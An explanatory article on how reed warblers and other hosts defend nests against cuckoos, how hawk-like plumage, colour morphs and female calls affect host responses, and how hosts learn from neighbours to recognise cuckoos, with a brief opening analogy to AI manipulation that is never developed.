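# How birds learn from neighbours to recognise cuckoos, how varied disguises may defeat that learning, and whether AI manipulation could do the same to people

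## Cuckoos, reed warblers and the defence of the nest

The common cuckoo (*Cuculus canorus*), a migratory bird of Europe and Asia, is a brood parasite. The female always lays her eggs in other birds' nests and leaves those birds, called hosts, to raise her young. One regular host is the reed warbler (*Acrocephalus scirpaceus*), a small songbird of reed beds. Reed warblers attack cuckoos near the nest, and they do so more readily after watching neighbours attack one. However, female cuckoos come in two colour forms, and some biologists think the rarer form benefits when hosts have learned to recognise only the more common one.

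People also warn one another about swindlers, false messages and, lately, manipulation through AI systems (language models and the products built on them). Such warnings might fail in the same way if the manipulator keeps changing appearance. Biologists have tested this idea in experiments with cuckoos and their hosts.

### How a cuckoo takes over a nest

Each female cuckoo tends to favour one host species, and her eggs resemble that host's eggs more or less closely. She watches from a perch, often a tree overlooking the reeds, until she finds a nest at the right stage. Late in the afternoon, during the few days when the host is laying its own clutch, she flies to the nest, removes one host egg, lays her own in its place and leaves, all in less than ten seconds (Davies 1999, *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*). She lays about eight eggs in a season, usually each in a different nest.

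Laying quickly and in the afternoon would both help a cuckoo avoid being caught by the host. Warblers lay at dawn and are more often away from the nest in the afternoon. When Davies and his colleagues put imitation cuckoo eggs into reed warbler nests, the warblers threw out more of the eggs added at dawn. They also threw out more if they had seen a stuffed cuckoo on the nest.

The cuckoo's egg needs one day less incubation than the host's eggs, so it usually hatches first. Within hours the chick, still naked and blind, pushes the other eggs and any hatched chicks out of the nest. The foster parents then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves, while it grows to six times their own weight.

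### Two lines of defence

Before the cuckoo lays, a host can mob her by approaching, calling at her and sometimes striking her near the nest. Afterwards, it can reject the egg by throwing it out or deserting the clutch.

Egg rejection is the more obvious remedy but it is expensive, and Davies worked out how expensive. A typical reed warbler nest holds four eggs. A pair that accepts whatever it finds keeps all four if no cuckoo comes and ends with nothing if one does. A pair that tries to reject a well-matched cuckoo egg picks the wrong egg 30% of the time, and then the cuckoo stays and the brood is lost. In the other 70% of cases it removes the right egg but breaks, on average, half an egg of its own, which leaves it 2.5. Its average return from a nest with a cuckoo egg is therefore 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs. In a nest without one, the same mistakes reduce four eggs to about 3.6. If cuckoos lay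 in a share *p* of nests, rejection is the better policy only when

1.75*p* + 3.6(1 − *p*) > 4(1 − *p*),

which holds once *p* passes about 19%. Davies put the share for Britain as a whole at 6%. Over most of the country, then, a reed warbler with no particular reason for suspicion does better to accept a good copy, and it gains all the more if it can keep the cuckoo from laying.

Mobbing and egg rejection appear to work separately. Thorogood and Davies (2016), in *Combining personal with social information facilitates host defences*, found that 2 of 10 pairs that mobbed a cuckoo later rejected a strange egg, against 3 of 8 pairs that had not mobbed. Eighteen pairs are too few to exclude a modest link, but there is no evidence here that pairs that mob are more likely to reject strange eggs.

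### Wicken Fen and the two warblers

Much of what biologists know about mobbing by reed warblers comes from Wicken Fen, a wetland in Cambridgeshire, England, where Davies and his colleagues have studied the birds since 1985. Thorogood and Davies (2013) reported in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* that each pair there defends a strip of 11 to 35 metres along the reed fringe of a waterway. Neighbours are close enough to hear each other's alarm calls, which carry up to 40 metres, according to the University of Cambridge.

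To measure mobbing, researchers set a dummy cuckoo, either stuffed or made of painted wood, against the rim of the nest. Once the first warbler comes within a metre, they count its rasps (harsh scolding calls) and bill snaps for five minutes. Birds that rasp and snap more also come closer and strike more often, so the count is a reasonable measure of aggression. Researchers often use a wooden parrot of the same length as a harmless control, and reed warblers rarely mob it.

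Other research groups have studied the great reed warbler (*Acrocephalus arundinaceus*), a larger relative that responds far more violently. In the experiments in *Uncovering Dangerous Cheats*, all 17 great reed warbler pairs physically attacked a dummy cuckoo, while 71% of the same pairs never touched a dummy dove. Such attacks are dangerous to cuckoos. In *Color plumage polymorphism and predator mimicry in brood parasites*, Trnka and Grim (2013) reported a female cuckoo dead beneath a great reed warbler's nest at their site in Slovakia.

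Great reed warblers also reject foreign eggs more often than reed warblers do. Where the two species live side by side, *Continuous Variation Rather than Specialization in the Egg Phenotypes of Cuckoos* gives rejection rates for eggs painted a plain, foreign colour of 92.9% in great reed warblers and 61.8% in reed warblers. A disguise that makes a reed warbler hesitate may therefore do little against a great reed warbler, and results from one species do not necessarily apply to the other.

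### Whether mobbing pays

Mobbing takes time and is risky, so the behaviour should persist only if it keeps some cuckoos out. This was hard to establish because observers seldom see a cuckoo's visit, which lasts ten seconds. In *Strategic variation in mobbing as a front line of defense*, Welbergen and Davies (2009) presented dummy cuckoos at reed warbler nests, noted which pairs mobbed, and compared how often real cuckoos had laid in the nests of mobbers and non-mobbers. Scientific American's news report *Mob Scene* gives the number of nests as 191. About half of the pairs mobbed, according to the Cell Press release *Birds' strategic mobbing fends off parasitic invaders* (2009).

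The benefit of mobbing depended on the site. Where trees and bushes gave cuckoos somewhere to hide and watch, mobbing was associated with a fourfold reduction in parasitism, as Thorogood and Davies restated the result in 2016. At low-risk sites, mobbers did no better than other pairs, and there were hints that the commotion attracted cuckoos. Pairs at greater risk were more likely to mob, which roughly matches where mobbing helped.

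These figures compare birds that chose to mob with birds that did not, so some of the fourfold gap could come from other differences between them. Mobbers might, for example, be older or more experienced birds that also hide their nests better. *Evolutionary significance of antiparasite, antipredator and learning phenotypes of avian nest defence* (Campobello and Sealy, 2018) independently supports the idea that mobbing protects reed warbler nests. Cuckoos laid in 24% of the 169 nests studied, and the pairs that rasped most at a dummy escaped more often than the quieter ones. The paper found no such protection in the yellow warbler, a North American host of a different brood parasite, the brown-headed cowbird.

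How mobbing deters cuckoos is less certain. A cuckoo may fear injury. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Fatal mobbing and attack of the common cuckoo by its warbler hosts*, recorded several Oriental reed warblers, a related species, pecking a female cuckoo to death. Thorogood and Davies suggested that cuckoos also avoid pairs that mob because the calls alert neighbours, whose nests the cuckoo may want to use later in the season.

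### What mobbing costs

The gravest risk for a warbler defending its nest is attacking a sparrowhawk that it has mistaken for a cuckoo. Sparrowhawks look much like grey cuckoos but prey on small birds, so the warbler may die. Noise is also risky because predators can hear it. Campobello and Sealy found that reed warblers whose distraction behaviour (mainly restless changes of perch) increased over successive encounters with dummies lost more nests to egg predators. That result only just reached statistical significance, and pairs that reacted strongly the first time lost fewer nests than pairs that reacted weakly.

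Cuckoos also listen to the warblers' alarm calls. Marton, Fülöp and colleagues (2019) tested this at 51 great reed warbler nests in central Hungary in *Host alarm calls attract the unwanted attention*. At each nest they watched for cuckoos during two minutes of silence, then provoked the owners into two minutes of mobbing with recorded alarm calls and a 3D-printed cuckoo, hidden in the reeds so that real cuckoos could not see it. A female cuckoo was present in only 14 trials, but in those the females called or flew towards the warblers more during the mobbing than before it.

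In a second experiment, the team used recordings instead of live warblers, playing them from a loudspeaker at 32 places where they had just heard a female cuckoo. Female cuckoos approached in 5 of the 16 trials with warbler alarm calls and in none of the 16 with collared dove calls. Cuckoos probably need such clues because the nests are hard to see. Only one of the 16 nests that the team filmed from a drone was visible.

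To test whether alarm calls are linked to cuckoo eggs in nests, and not only to approaches to a loudspeaker, Marton and colleagues visited 170 nests during laying and noted whether the owners gave alarm calls at the human visitor. Those that did were more likely to have a cuckoo egg. The researchers noted that the cause could run the other way, because a pair that has already met a cuckoo at its nest may become jumpier and call more at everyone.

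*Exploiting Nest Defense Behavior of Hosts* (Liu and Liang, 2025) describes a cuckoo filmed in China in May 2024 near the well-hidden nest of a grey bushchat, a small songbird that nests in holes and banks. The male bushchat called at the cuckoo, chased it and pecked its head. The cuckoo kept returning, and at one point got into a laying posture in the wrong place. It finally found the nest and laid in about seven seconds while the male was still attacking. Liu and Liang concluded that the male's defence had revealed the nest's location. It may have, but this is a single case, and the cuckoo might have found the nest anyway.

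These findings may differ from the fourfold benefit in England because of whether the cuckoo has already found the nest. Alarm calls give her no new information if she has located it from a nearby tree, and an attack may then put her off, but the calls give a clue to a cuckoo that is still searching. This explanation would account for the hints of attraction at the English low-risk sites. It fits the Hungarian site less well, because cuckoos there lay in 50 to 70% of great reed warbler nests and the noisier pairs still seemed to fare worse. The two studies differ in species and in what the birds were calling at, and no one has yet run the same test on both warblers.

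### Why a host needs to know which intruder it faces

A reed warbler that sees a grey, barred, hawk-like bird near its nest has to judge whether it is a cuckoo or a sparrowhawk. The warbler may lose its brood if it fails to mob a cuckoo, but it may be killed if it approaches a sparrowhawk. Let *p* be the chance that the bird is a cuckoo, *b* the average gain from mobbing a cuckoo and *c* the average loss from approaching a hawk. Mobbing is worthwhile when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*). If the loss is nine times the gain, the warbler should mob only when it is more than 90% sure that the bird is a cuckoo.

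Reed warblers treat cuckoos and hawks differently. Davies noted that they attack cuckoos near the nest but mob hawks from a safe distance. He also noted that they stop attacking cuckoos once their young have left the nest, when a cuckoo can no longer harm them. In two periods of testing at Wicken Fen, only 9 of 35 pairs mobbed a dummy sparrowhawk at the nest.

The cuckoo's hawk-like plumage makes the judgement harder. In mimicry, one species resembles another, which changes how a third treats it. In Batesian mimicry, the mimic is harmless but resembles a dangerous animal, so others keep away from it. A cuckoo is harmless to an adult warbler but not to its brood. Experiments indicate that the cuckoo's resemblance to a hawk deters reed warblers.

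All adult male cuckoos are grey above, with dark bars on a pale belly. Some females look much the same, but others are rufous, a reddish brown with dark barring. Biologists call each colour form a morph, and the lasting presence of two or more morphs in one population a polymorphism. The grey morph resembles the sparrowhawk, and the rufous morph may resemble the kestrel, a falcon less dangerous to adult songbirds. Trnka and Grim collected estimates that put the rufous share of females at about 1% in England, 10% at a Czech site, 40% at their own Slovak site and 60% in Hungary. The Slovak figure is only approximate because it is based on eight females in 2012, backed by sightings from earlier years.

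A warbler can draw on its own past encounters, which biologists call personal information, to judge what it is looking at. Few birds build up much of it, because cuckoos hide, their visits are short, and only 33 to 52% of adult reed warblers survive from one year to the next. A warbler may also use cues from its surroundings. Welbergen and Davies (2012), in *Direct and indirect assessment of parasitism risk by a cuckoo host*, proposed that the distance from the nest to a likely cuckoo perch could be one such cue.

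The remaining source is the behaviour of other birds, or social information. Biologists call it social learning when this information produces a lasting change in behaviour. Davies and Welbergen reported in *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism* (2009) that reed warblers mob cuckoos more after watching neighbours do so. Thorogood and Davies thought that a neighbour's alarm might make a warbler surer that the hawk-like bird in the area is a cuckoo, which would raise *p* in the inequality above. A warbler that has watched its neighbours mob a grey cuckoo has good reason to raise *p* for the next grey bird it sees, but much less obvious reason to raise it for a reddish-brown one.

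## Experiments on the cuckoo's resemblance to a hawk

Cuckoos and sparrowhawks both have a long tail, a dark back and bars across a pale belly, and people have remarked on the likeness since antiquity. Pliny believed that cuckoos disappeared from Europe in winter because they turned into hawks. Yong recounts in *Cuckoos mimic hawks to fool small birds* that Aristotle had already rejected that idea because cuckoos lack a hawk's talons and hooked beak.

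The likeness could have arisen without any deception. A sparrowhawk surprises its prey and a cuckoo spies on nests from a perch, so both benefit from being hard to see, and bars help to break up a bird's outline. Comparisons between cuckoo species suggest mimicry. Barred underparts are more common in cuckoos that are brood parasites than in those that raise their own young. York's review *The Evolution of Predator Resemblance in Avian Brood Parasites* (2021) cites evidence that hawk-like features appeared only after parasitism had evolved. The University of Cambridge also reported that the bars of many cuckoos match those of a bird of prey in the same region. But camouflage could also explain these patterns, because a parasite has extra reason to hide from its hosts, and birds that share a habitat may need the same camouflage. Researchers therefore had to test whether small birds react to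 a cuckoo as they would to a hawk.

### How the tests work

The basic test needs three dummies: a cuckoo, a hawk and a harmless bird of similar size as a control. If the resemblance protects the cuckoo, small birds should be about as wary of it as they are of the hawk, and less wary of the control. To find out which part of the cuckoo's appearance matters, experimenters then change one feature, such as the barred breast, and keep the rest the same.

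The choice of test species also matters. A species that cuckoos do not parasitise has had no reason to evolve a way of recognising them, so its reaction indicates how hawk-like a cuckoo looks to small birds in general. Hosts may have become better at telling cuckoos from hawks, but only tests on hosts can establish whether the resemblance helps a cuckoo reach a nest.

### Tits at a feeder

In *Cuckoo-hawk mimicry?* (2008), Davies and Welbergen began with great tits and blue tits, small woodland birds that are hunted by sparrowhawks but unsuitable as cuckoo hosts. They set up peanut feeders at three sites around Cambridge and placed a stuffed sparrowhawk, cuckoo or collared dove nearby. They also used a teal, a small duck that never visits feeders, to test whether the tits avoided any bird they did not expect to see there.

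Over five minutes, many tits came to feeders with a teal beside them and stayed for a minute on average, according to Yong. None approached a feeder with a hawk, and the only one that approached a feeder with a cuckoo fled within 30 seconds. The others gave alarm calls and withdrew to high perches several metres away, and they remained reluctant to feed after the researchers removed the hawk or cuckoo.

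Davies and Welbergen then pinned white silk over the undersides of the hawks, cuckoos and doves, and drew black bars on some of the pieces with a felt-tip pen. The tits treated a barred cuckoo like a hawk and an unbarred one like a dove. But they were as alarmed by a plain hawk as by a barred one, and showed little alarm at a barred dove, although Yong reports that barred doves kept more tits away than plain doves did. Bars therefore seem to matter most on a bird that already looks somewhat like a hawk. Perhaps tits respond to several features together, and a cuckoo has just enough of the others that adding bars makes tits treat it as a hawk.

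These results are good evidence that small birds can mistake a cuckoo for a hawk. They are weaker evidence about hosts, because a tit that leaves a feeder for five minutes loses only a few peanuts, whereas a warbler that stays away from its nest while a cuckoo is there may lose its whole brood.

### Reed warblers at the nest

*Reed warblers discriminate cuckoos from sparrowhawks with graded alarm signals* (2008) reports that, in experiments, reed warblers were more likely to mob a stuffed cuckoo than a stuffed sparrowhawk or teal, and mobbed the cuckoo more strongly.

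The warblers used the same calls for cuckoos as for every other intruder, but varied how much they used them according to what the intruder was and how close it stood to the nest. The calls thus seem to convey how urgent the threat is. Mates and neighbours often came to look, and when the researchers played recordings of mobbing calls, faster repetition attracted more birds. The calls probably do more than attract help, because warblers kept calling after other birds had arrived and sometimes chased those birds away. A neighbour that hears the calls can tell that a nest is in danger, but it probably has to see the intruder to know what kind of bird it is.

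The cuckoo's hawk-like bars still deter reed warblers, a regular host, even though the warblers can tell a cuckoo from a hawk and, according to York's review, mob cuckoos about three times as intensely as they mob hawks. Welbergen and Davies (2011), in *A parasite in wolf's clothing*, tested the effect of the bars by changing the breasts of stuffed cuckoos so that some had bars and others did not. The warblers were more reluctant to approach and mob the barred cuckoos.

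These two findings are compatible if a warbler is often unsure what it is looking at. By the rule given earlier, it should mob only if the chance *p* that the intruder is a cuckoo is high enough, and what it sees changes that chance. In terms of odds,

odds of a cuckoo after looking = odds before looking × (chance that a cuckoo looks like this ÷ chance that a hawk looks like this).

Suppose again that the loss is nine times the gain, so the warbler should mob only if the odds that the bird is a cuckoo are more than 9 to 1. If a cuckoo looked exactly like a hawk, the ratio in brackets would be 1, and looking would not help the warbler, which would have to rely on how often each bird visits. Real cuckoos differ somewhat from hawks, which raises the ratio above 1. Hiding the bars raises it further, because hawks have bars. York's review takes a similar approach using signal detection theory,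 the mathematical study of decisions based on uncertain evidence.

The 2011 experiment tested how the warblers behaved towards a dummy. The further claim that bars help cuckoos lay more eggs depends on separate evidence that mobbing keeps cuckoos away.

### Great reed warblers and the yellow eye

Bars had a different effect on great reed warblers. In *Uncovering Dangerous Cheats*, Trnka, Prokop and Grim placed two stuffed birds side by side, half a metre from the nest, at 54 nests beside fishponds in Slovakia. They counted how often the warblers struck each bird in the minute after the first strike. The stuffed birds included ordinary cuckoos and doves, a bird with a cuckoo's front and a dove's rear, another with a dove's front and a cuckoo's rear, and a cuckoo whose yellow eyes had been painted black.

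The head had the most effect on aggression. Of 19 pairs shown the two composite birds, 18 directed more attacks at the one with the cuckoo's front. Of 18 pairs shown a normal cuckoo beside a black-eyed one, 16 attacked the normal cuckoo more. Across all the tests, birds with yellow eyes received about 14 times as many strikes, and birds with barred underparts about 1.8 times as many. Eye colour explained 63% of the variation in aggression and bars only 3%. The effect of the bars is also less certain, because great reed warblers attacked a cuckoo with a dove's plain underparts about as much as a complete cuckoo.

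The researchers suggested that this has to do with the angle of view. Great reed warblers usually come back to the nest from above, where they can see an intruder's eyes but not much of its belly. Small birds that mob a cuckoo on a high perch approach from below and may pay more attention to the bars.

*Cuckoo eyes are an important identification cue for the Oriental reed warbler* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence. The team put 3D-printed cuckoos near warbler nests in north-east China. Warblers mobbed or attacked the cuckoo at 13 of 26 nests when its eyes were visible, but at only 2 of 15 when tape covered them. Covering the eyes of a printed dove made no clear difference. To check whether the tape itself was responsible, the team taped the chests of some cuckoos instead, and warblers mobbed or attacked 4 of those 9. The difference between 4 of 9 and 2 of 15 is not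 statistically significant on its own, and Yan and colleagues acknowledged that the tape might have affected the result.

A warbler can use the yellow eye to tell a cuckoo from a dove, but the host's main problem is telling a cuckoo from a sparrowhawk, which also has yellow eyes. For that it needs another cue. Trnka, Prokop and Grim suggested the beak or the posture, but they had not tested either.

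### Whether fear of barred birds depends on sparrowhawks

Barred underparts made English reed warblers hold back and, if anything, made Slovak great reed warblers attack more. Trnka, Prokop and Grim proposed that the difference depends on whether sparrowhawks hunt nearby. Sparrowhawks are common at the English site and eat reed warblers. A warbler that wrongly avoids a cuckoo can still throw out the egg later, but one that wrongly attacks a hawk may die. At the Slovak ponds, the researchers never saw a sparrowhawk during the breeding season, and no other bird there had barred underparts. A barred bird near the nest was therefore almost certainly a cuckoo, so *p* in the rule above is close to 1, and mobbing is worthwhile even if attacking a hawk would be very dangerous.

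Later work at the same site partly fits this explanation. Trnka and Grim found that 13 of 14 great reed warbler pairs struck a stuffed sparrowhawk more than the dove beside it, so these birds were hardly afraid of hawks. But when a sparrowhawk stood next to a grey cuckoo, 22 of 23 pairs struck the cuckoo more. The warblers could therefore recognise a cuckoo and were not just attacking anything with bars, even though sparrowhawks do not breed in the area.

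Comparisons between sites are harder to interpret. In the results that Trnka and Grim collected from other studies, great reed warblers physically attacked grey cuckoo dummies in 17% of cases at a Czech site with sparrowhawks and in 50% at a Hungarian site without them, as expected if fear of sparrowhawks deters attacks. But attacks on rufous dummies, which look less like sparrowhawks, were also more common at the Hungarian site (73%, compared with 21% at the Czech site). This difference was just as large, so fear of sparrowhawks is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Cuckoos also lay in far more nests in Hungary, which could make the warblers there more aggressive towards any cuckoo.

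The original comparison between England and Slovakia has a similar weakness. The two host species differed in size, and the English researchers measured approaches and calls while the Slovak team counted blows. Trnka, Prokop and Grim themselves said they could not draw a firm conclusion. A better test would show barred and unbarred cuckoos to a single host species at several sites where cuckoos are about equally common, some with sparrowhawks and some without. For now, the explanation is plausible but largely untested.

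### Shrikes and drongos

The red-backed shrike, a songbird that also hunts small vertebrates, resists the disguise in another way. It was once a common cuckoo host in Europe but is now a rare one. In *Red‐backed shrike (Lanius collurio) versus common cuckoo (Cuculus canorus)* (2022), Krausová, Veselý and colleagues placed a cloth cuckoo, sparrowhawk or turtle dove about a metre from each of 88 shrike nests in the Czech Republic and watched for ten minutes. Almost 60% of the shrikes tested with the cuckoo attacked it. The shrikes rarely attacked the sparrowhawk, and mostly gave alarm calls and flew over it instead.

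These shrikes were evidently wary of sparrowhawks but still attacked cuckoos. A host that can tell the two birds apart can therefore resist the disguise even where hawks live. However, the dummies may have made telling them apart easier than it is in nature. The sparrowhawk was a male with reddish underparts and the cuckoo was grey and white, so the shrikes could have used a colour difference that is smaller or absent between a cuckoo and a female sparrowhawk.

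Krausová and colleagues suggested that such attacks may partly explain why cuckoos stopped using shrikes as hosts. Shrikes are also good at rejecting cuckoo eggs in some places and breed at low density in others, which could also have contributed. No cuckoo eggs had been found in shrike nests at the study site for 20 years, which indicates that the aggression can persist when cuckoos are no longer much of a threat.

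Telling a cuckoo from a hawk may not matter much for some hosts, because they attack both. Attwood, Lund and colleagues (2023), in *Aggressive hosts are undeterred by a cuckoo's hawk mimicry*, found that fork-tailed drongos in Africa strongly attacked and mobbed dummies of both a hawk and the African cuckoo, a relative of the common cuckoo. Looking like a hawk might even be a disadvantage against such hosts, since it gives them another reason to attack.

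### The female's call

The female cuckoo may also sound like a hawk. Males give the familiar two-note call, but females have a rapid bubbling call that they often give just after laying. In *Female cuckoo calls misdirect host defences towards the wrong enemy*, York and Davies played recordings at 24 reed warbler nests and to 60 tits at feeders. Both reed warblers and tits became watchful much more often when they heard a female cuckoo or a sparrowhawk than when they heard a male cuckoo or a dove. At other reed warbler nests, the researchers painted one egg brown, put a wooden cuckoo on the nest and played one of the four calls. A day later, the warblers had kept the brown egg in 26 of 35 nests after a female cuckoo or hawk call, compared with 12 of 35 after a male cuckoo or dove call. The calls had no detectable effect on reed warblers' mobbing, but *Female common cuckoo calls dampen the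 mobbing intensity of great reed warbler* reports that the bubbling call reduced mobbing by great reed warblers, a more aggressive species, so a cuckoo's voice may help even where its plumage does not.

It is less clear whether hosts mistake the female cuckoo's call for a hawk's. In *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) found that the call made Oriental reed warblers leave their nests in two Chinese populations, but in one of them a sparrowhawk's call had no more effect than a dove's. They suspected that the cuckoo call's fast rhythm alone alarms the birds, although their hawk recordings were slower than those York and Davies had used. Red-backed shrikes can tell the calls apart. In *Red-backed Shrikes (Lanius collurio) resist acoustic mimicry by the Common Cuckoo*, published online in December 2025, Sulej, Charalambidou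 and Golawski tested shrikes at 62 nests in Poland. The birds reacted to the two calls about equally often, but they tended to approach the cuckoo call and hide from the hawk call, and they looked up at the sky only for the hawk call. Migrating shrikes in Cyprus, which had no nests to defend, reacted to hawk calls but did not clearly react more to cuckoo calls than to dove calls.

### What the resemblance achieves

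Biologists usually describe the cuckoo's plumage as Batesian mimicry. York questions this label in her review, partly because a hawk's bars are camouflage and not a signal to other birds. Batesian mimics are also supposed to harm the species they resemble, and she finds it hard to see how cuckoos harm hawks. She prefers the broader term "adaptive resemblance". Whichever term is used, bars made reed warblers hold back in experiments.

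The cuckoo's hawk-like plumage deters reed warblers, even though they can often recognise a cuckoo, because mistaking a hawk for a cuckoo could kill them. A closer look would show that a cuckoo has no talons or hooked beak, but Davies argued that inspecting a possible hawk is too risky for small birds. Waiting also gives a cuckoo time to lay. A reed warbler therefore has good reason to find out beforehand whether cuckoos are about and what they look like, so that it needs less evidence from the intruder itself before it attacks.

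## Experiments in which hosts learn from their neighbours

A reed warbler can learn about cuckoos by going to look when its neighbours start calling. According to Thorogood and Davies (2016), observations of colour-ringed birds show that mobbing usually attracts only the pairs next door. The calls do not identify the intruder, so a visiting bird has to see it for itself. Researchers can stage a mobbing with a dummy and a loudspeaker, then test whether the visitors behave differently at their own nests.

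### A cuckoo or a parrot on the next territory

In *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism*, Davies and Welbergen first put dummies at the nest of the pair they were studying (the focal pair) and measured how strongly it mobbed them. They then placed a dummy on the adjoining territory, a cuckoo for some pairs and a parrot for others, and played recorded mobbing calls, which attracted the focal pair. Finally, they repeated the test at the focal pair's nest.

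After watching neighbours mob a cuckoo, focal pairs mobbed cuckoos more at their own nest, but they did not mob parrots more. Pairs that had watched neighbours mob a parrot did not change their response to either bird.

The parrot group helps to exclude two simpler explanations. One is that the warblers became more aggressive because they met a cuckoo at their nest a second time. *Learned recognition of brood parasitic cuckoos in the superb fairy-wren Malurus cyaneus* (Langmore, Feeney and colleagues, 2012) cites an earlier experiment in which reed warblers did this. But repeated tests at the nest did not make the parrot group more aggressive. The other explanation is that a commotion nearby makes warblers attack anything that approaches. In that case, mobbing around a parrot should also have had some effect, and the pairs that had watched a cuckoo should have mobbed parrots more too.

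The same comparison suggests that reed warblers learn more readily about some intruders than others. The University of Cambridge described them as "primed" to learn defences only against true threats. Some other birds are less selective. *Social learning and culture in birds*, a review, describes captive blackbirds that learned to mob an unfamiliar object after seeing or hearing another blackbird mob it. It also describes wild American crows that learned from other crows to mob people wearing a particular mask. People had worn the mask while trapping some of the crows, and the mobbing continued in that population for at least five years.

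Reed warblers might ignore a mobbed parrot even if they have no special limit on what they can learn. If a neighbour's alarm multiplied the odds that an intruder is a threat by ten, a warbler that gave a grey, barred bird a 20% chance of being a cuckoo would raise that to about 71%. If it gave a green parrot a one-in-a-thousand chance of being dangerous, it would raise that to only about 1%. It would then behave differently towards the cuckoo but not the parrot. Several alarms might persuade it that parrots are dangerous.

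In either case, the warblers treated cuckoos as more plausible enemies than parrots from the start. The experiment cannot show whether this bias was innate or learned, because wild adults may already have met cuckoos or seen other birds mob them.

### What the watching birds learn

Davies and Welbergen described their result as social learning, but Langmore and colleagues pointed out that it has two possible explanations. One is learned recognition, in which a warbler learns from its neighbours what a cuckoo looks like, or that a bird with that appearance is an enemy. The other is adjusted risk, in which the warbler already recognises cuckoos and learns only that one is nearby.

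In the odds rule given earlier, adjusted risk changes the odds of a cuckoo before the warbler looks at the intruder, while learned recognition changes what the warbler concludes from the intruder's appearance. Either would make the warbler mob a grey cuckoo more, so an experiment with one kind of cuckoo cannot easily distinguish them.

The difference affects whether an unusual disguise protects a cuckoo. A host that already knows the various forms of cuckoo should become warier of all of them when it hears that one is near, whereas a host that has learned what a cuckoo looks like from one example may miss a cuckoo of another colour. Later experiments therefore used both grey and rufous dummies.

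*Use of social over personal information enhances nest defense against avian brood parasitism* (Campobello and Sealy, 2011) compared what reed warblers learn from others with what they learn from being parasitised. The researchers used stuffed birds, changes to the clutch and recorded calls. Social cues made the warblers defend their nests more strongly against cuckoos in particular. Being parasitised, whether by a real cuckoo or in a simulation by the researchers, did not change how strongly they defended their nests. Campobello and Sealy thought that warblers rely on their neighbours because learning about cuckoos at first hand is harmful and the social cues are reliable.

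This result fits learned recognition slightly better than adjusted risk. A cuckoo egg in the nest is strong evidence that a cuckoo is nearby, so a warbler that only adjusted to risk should have mobbed more afterwards. The egg does not show what a cuckoo looks like, so it could not help a warbler recognise one. But this argument works only if the warblers noticed that something was wrong with the clutch, and reed warblers often accept a strange egg.

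Personal experience may matter more in other hosts. Campobello and Sealy (2011), in *Nest defence against avian brood parasites is promoted by egg-removal events*, found that egg removal strengthened nest defence in North American yellow warblers. Ruello, Sealy and Campobello (2026), in *Heterospecifics removing eggs*, say it is still unknown how hosts come to associate a particular intruder with a particular danger.

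### Fairy-wrens that had never met a cuckoo

To show that hosts learn to recognise cuckoos, researchers need birds that have never met one. They found some among superb fairy-wrens, which are small Australian songbirds. Fairy-wrens live in groups of a breeding female, a dominant male and up to five male helpers. Their main brood parasite is Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, and the similar shining bronze-cuckoo occasionally uses their nests. Both cuckoos are smaller than any local bird of prey and do not look like one. A fairy-wren that mobs a cuckoo therefore doesn't risk mobbing a hawk by mistake, and it has less need than a reed warbler to wait for evidence that cuckoos are nearby.

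Langmore and colleagues tested fairy-wrens at four sites within a 3.5 km radius around Canberra. Cuckoos regularly used two woodland reserves but rarely bred in the landscaped grounds of a botanic garden and a university. The grounds adjoined woodland where cuckoos bred, and young female fairy-wrens move 940 metres on average before they settle, so fairy-wrens from the different sites probably interbred. Inherited differences are therefore unlikely to explain differences in mobbing.

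The team put a freeze-dried shining bronze-cuckoo in a wire cage two metres from each nest and recorded the group's behaviour for five minutes. In a separate trial at each nest, they used a honeyeater, a harmless bird of similar size. They tested 16 groups at the sites with cuckoos and 16 at the sites without. Where cuckoos were common, whole groups typically mobbed the cuckoo, calling almost constantly and crawling over the cage. At the other sites, most groups reacted to it much as they did to the honeyeater.

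This pattern could also arise if birds adjust their behaviour to the current risk, since those that live where cuckoos are rare have little reason to mob them. To check, the researchers returned to one of the woodland sites in 2011, after bronze-cuckoos had failed to breed there in both 2010 and 2011. They listened for the whining call, a loud, rapid call that fairy-wrens give almost only to cuckoos. All three females with known experience of cuckoos gave it, compared with 2 of the 12 females with no known experience.

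All 15 females faced the same current risk, so it cannot explain the difference. The experienced females seem to have remembered cuckoos from 2009, when the birds last bred at the site. But there were only three experienced females, and they were probably older than most of the others. Age could have made them bolder, although greater general boldness would not explain why fairy-wrens give the whining call to cuckoos and hardly ever to honeyeaters.

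Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos had been laying at this site, but the dummy was a shining bronze-cuckoo because the team had no specimen of the other species. The fairy-wrens mobbed it anyway. Langmore and colleagues had expected this, because in earlier work a related fairy-wren had responded equally to the two cuckoos. A learned response can thus carry over to a second species if the two look alike, which biologists call generalisation.

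Experience of cuckoos might mean seeing one at the nest or watching others attack one. In *Superb fairy-wrens recognise an adult cuckoo … with some help*, Feeney describes an experiment he and Langmore published in 2013, which tested whether watching is enough. Bronze-cuckoos migrate away from the area near Canberra before the fairy-wrens finish breeding. The researchers identified 11 fairy-wrens that had hatched after the cuckoos left in 2011 and tested them in 2012 before the cuckoos returned, so these birds could not have seen a cuckoo there.

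The researchers first uncovered a caged cuckoo when each young bird was alone. They then showed it to the whole group, including birds that knew cuckoos, before testing the young bird alone again. They did the same with a honeyeater. In the first test, none of the young birds gave an alarm call or behaved aggressively towards the cuckoo. One hopped up to the cage and then sat on the nest. After seeing the experienced birds attack the cuckoo, the young birds gave whining and mobbing calls and attacked it vigorously. ANU's *Wrens prove there's safety in numbers* reports that they also spent significantly more time within half a metre of it. Their response to the honeyeater did not change.

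Adjusted risk cannot easily explain this result, because the young birds showed no sign of recognising a cuckoo until they had watched others attack it. They may not always have responded on their own in the last test, however. A photograph in Feeney's article shows a previously naive male attacking the cuckoo alongside an experienced female in a trial after the training, and he may have started the attack or joined hers. The team ran all the trials on a single day where possible, so the experiment measured what the birds had learned within hours. The evidence that fairy-wrens remember cuckoos for longer comes from the three experienced females.

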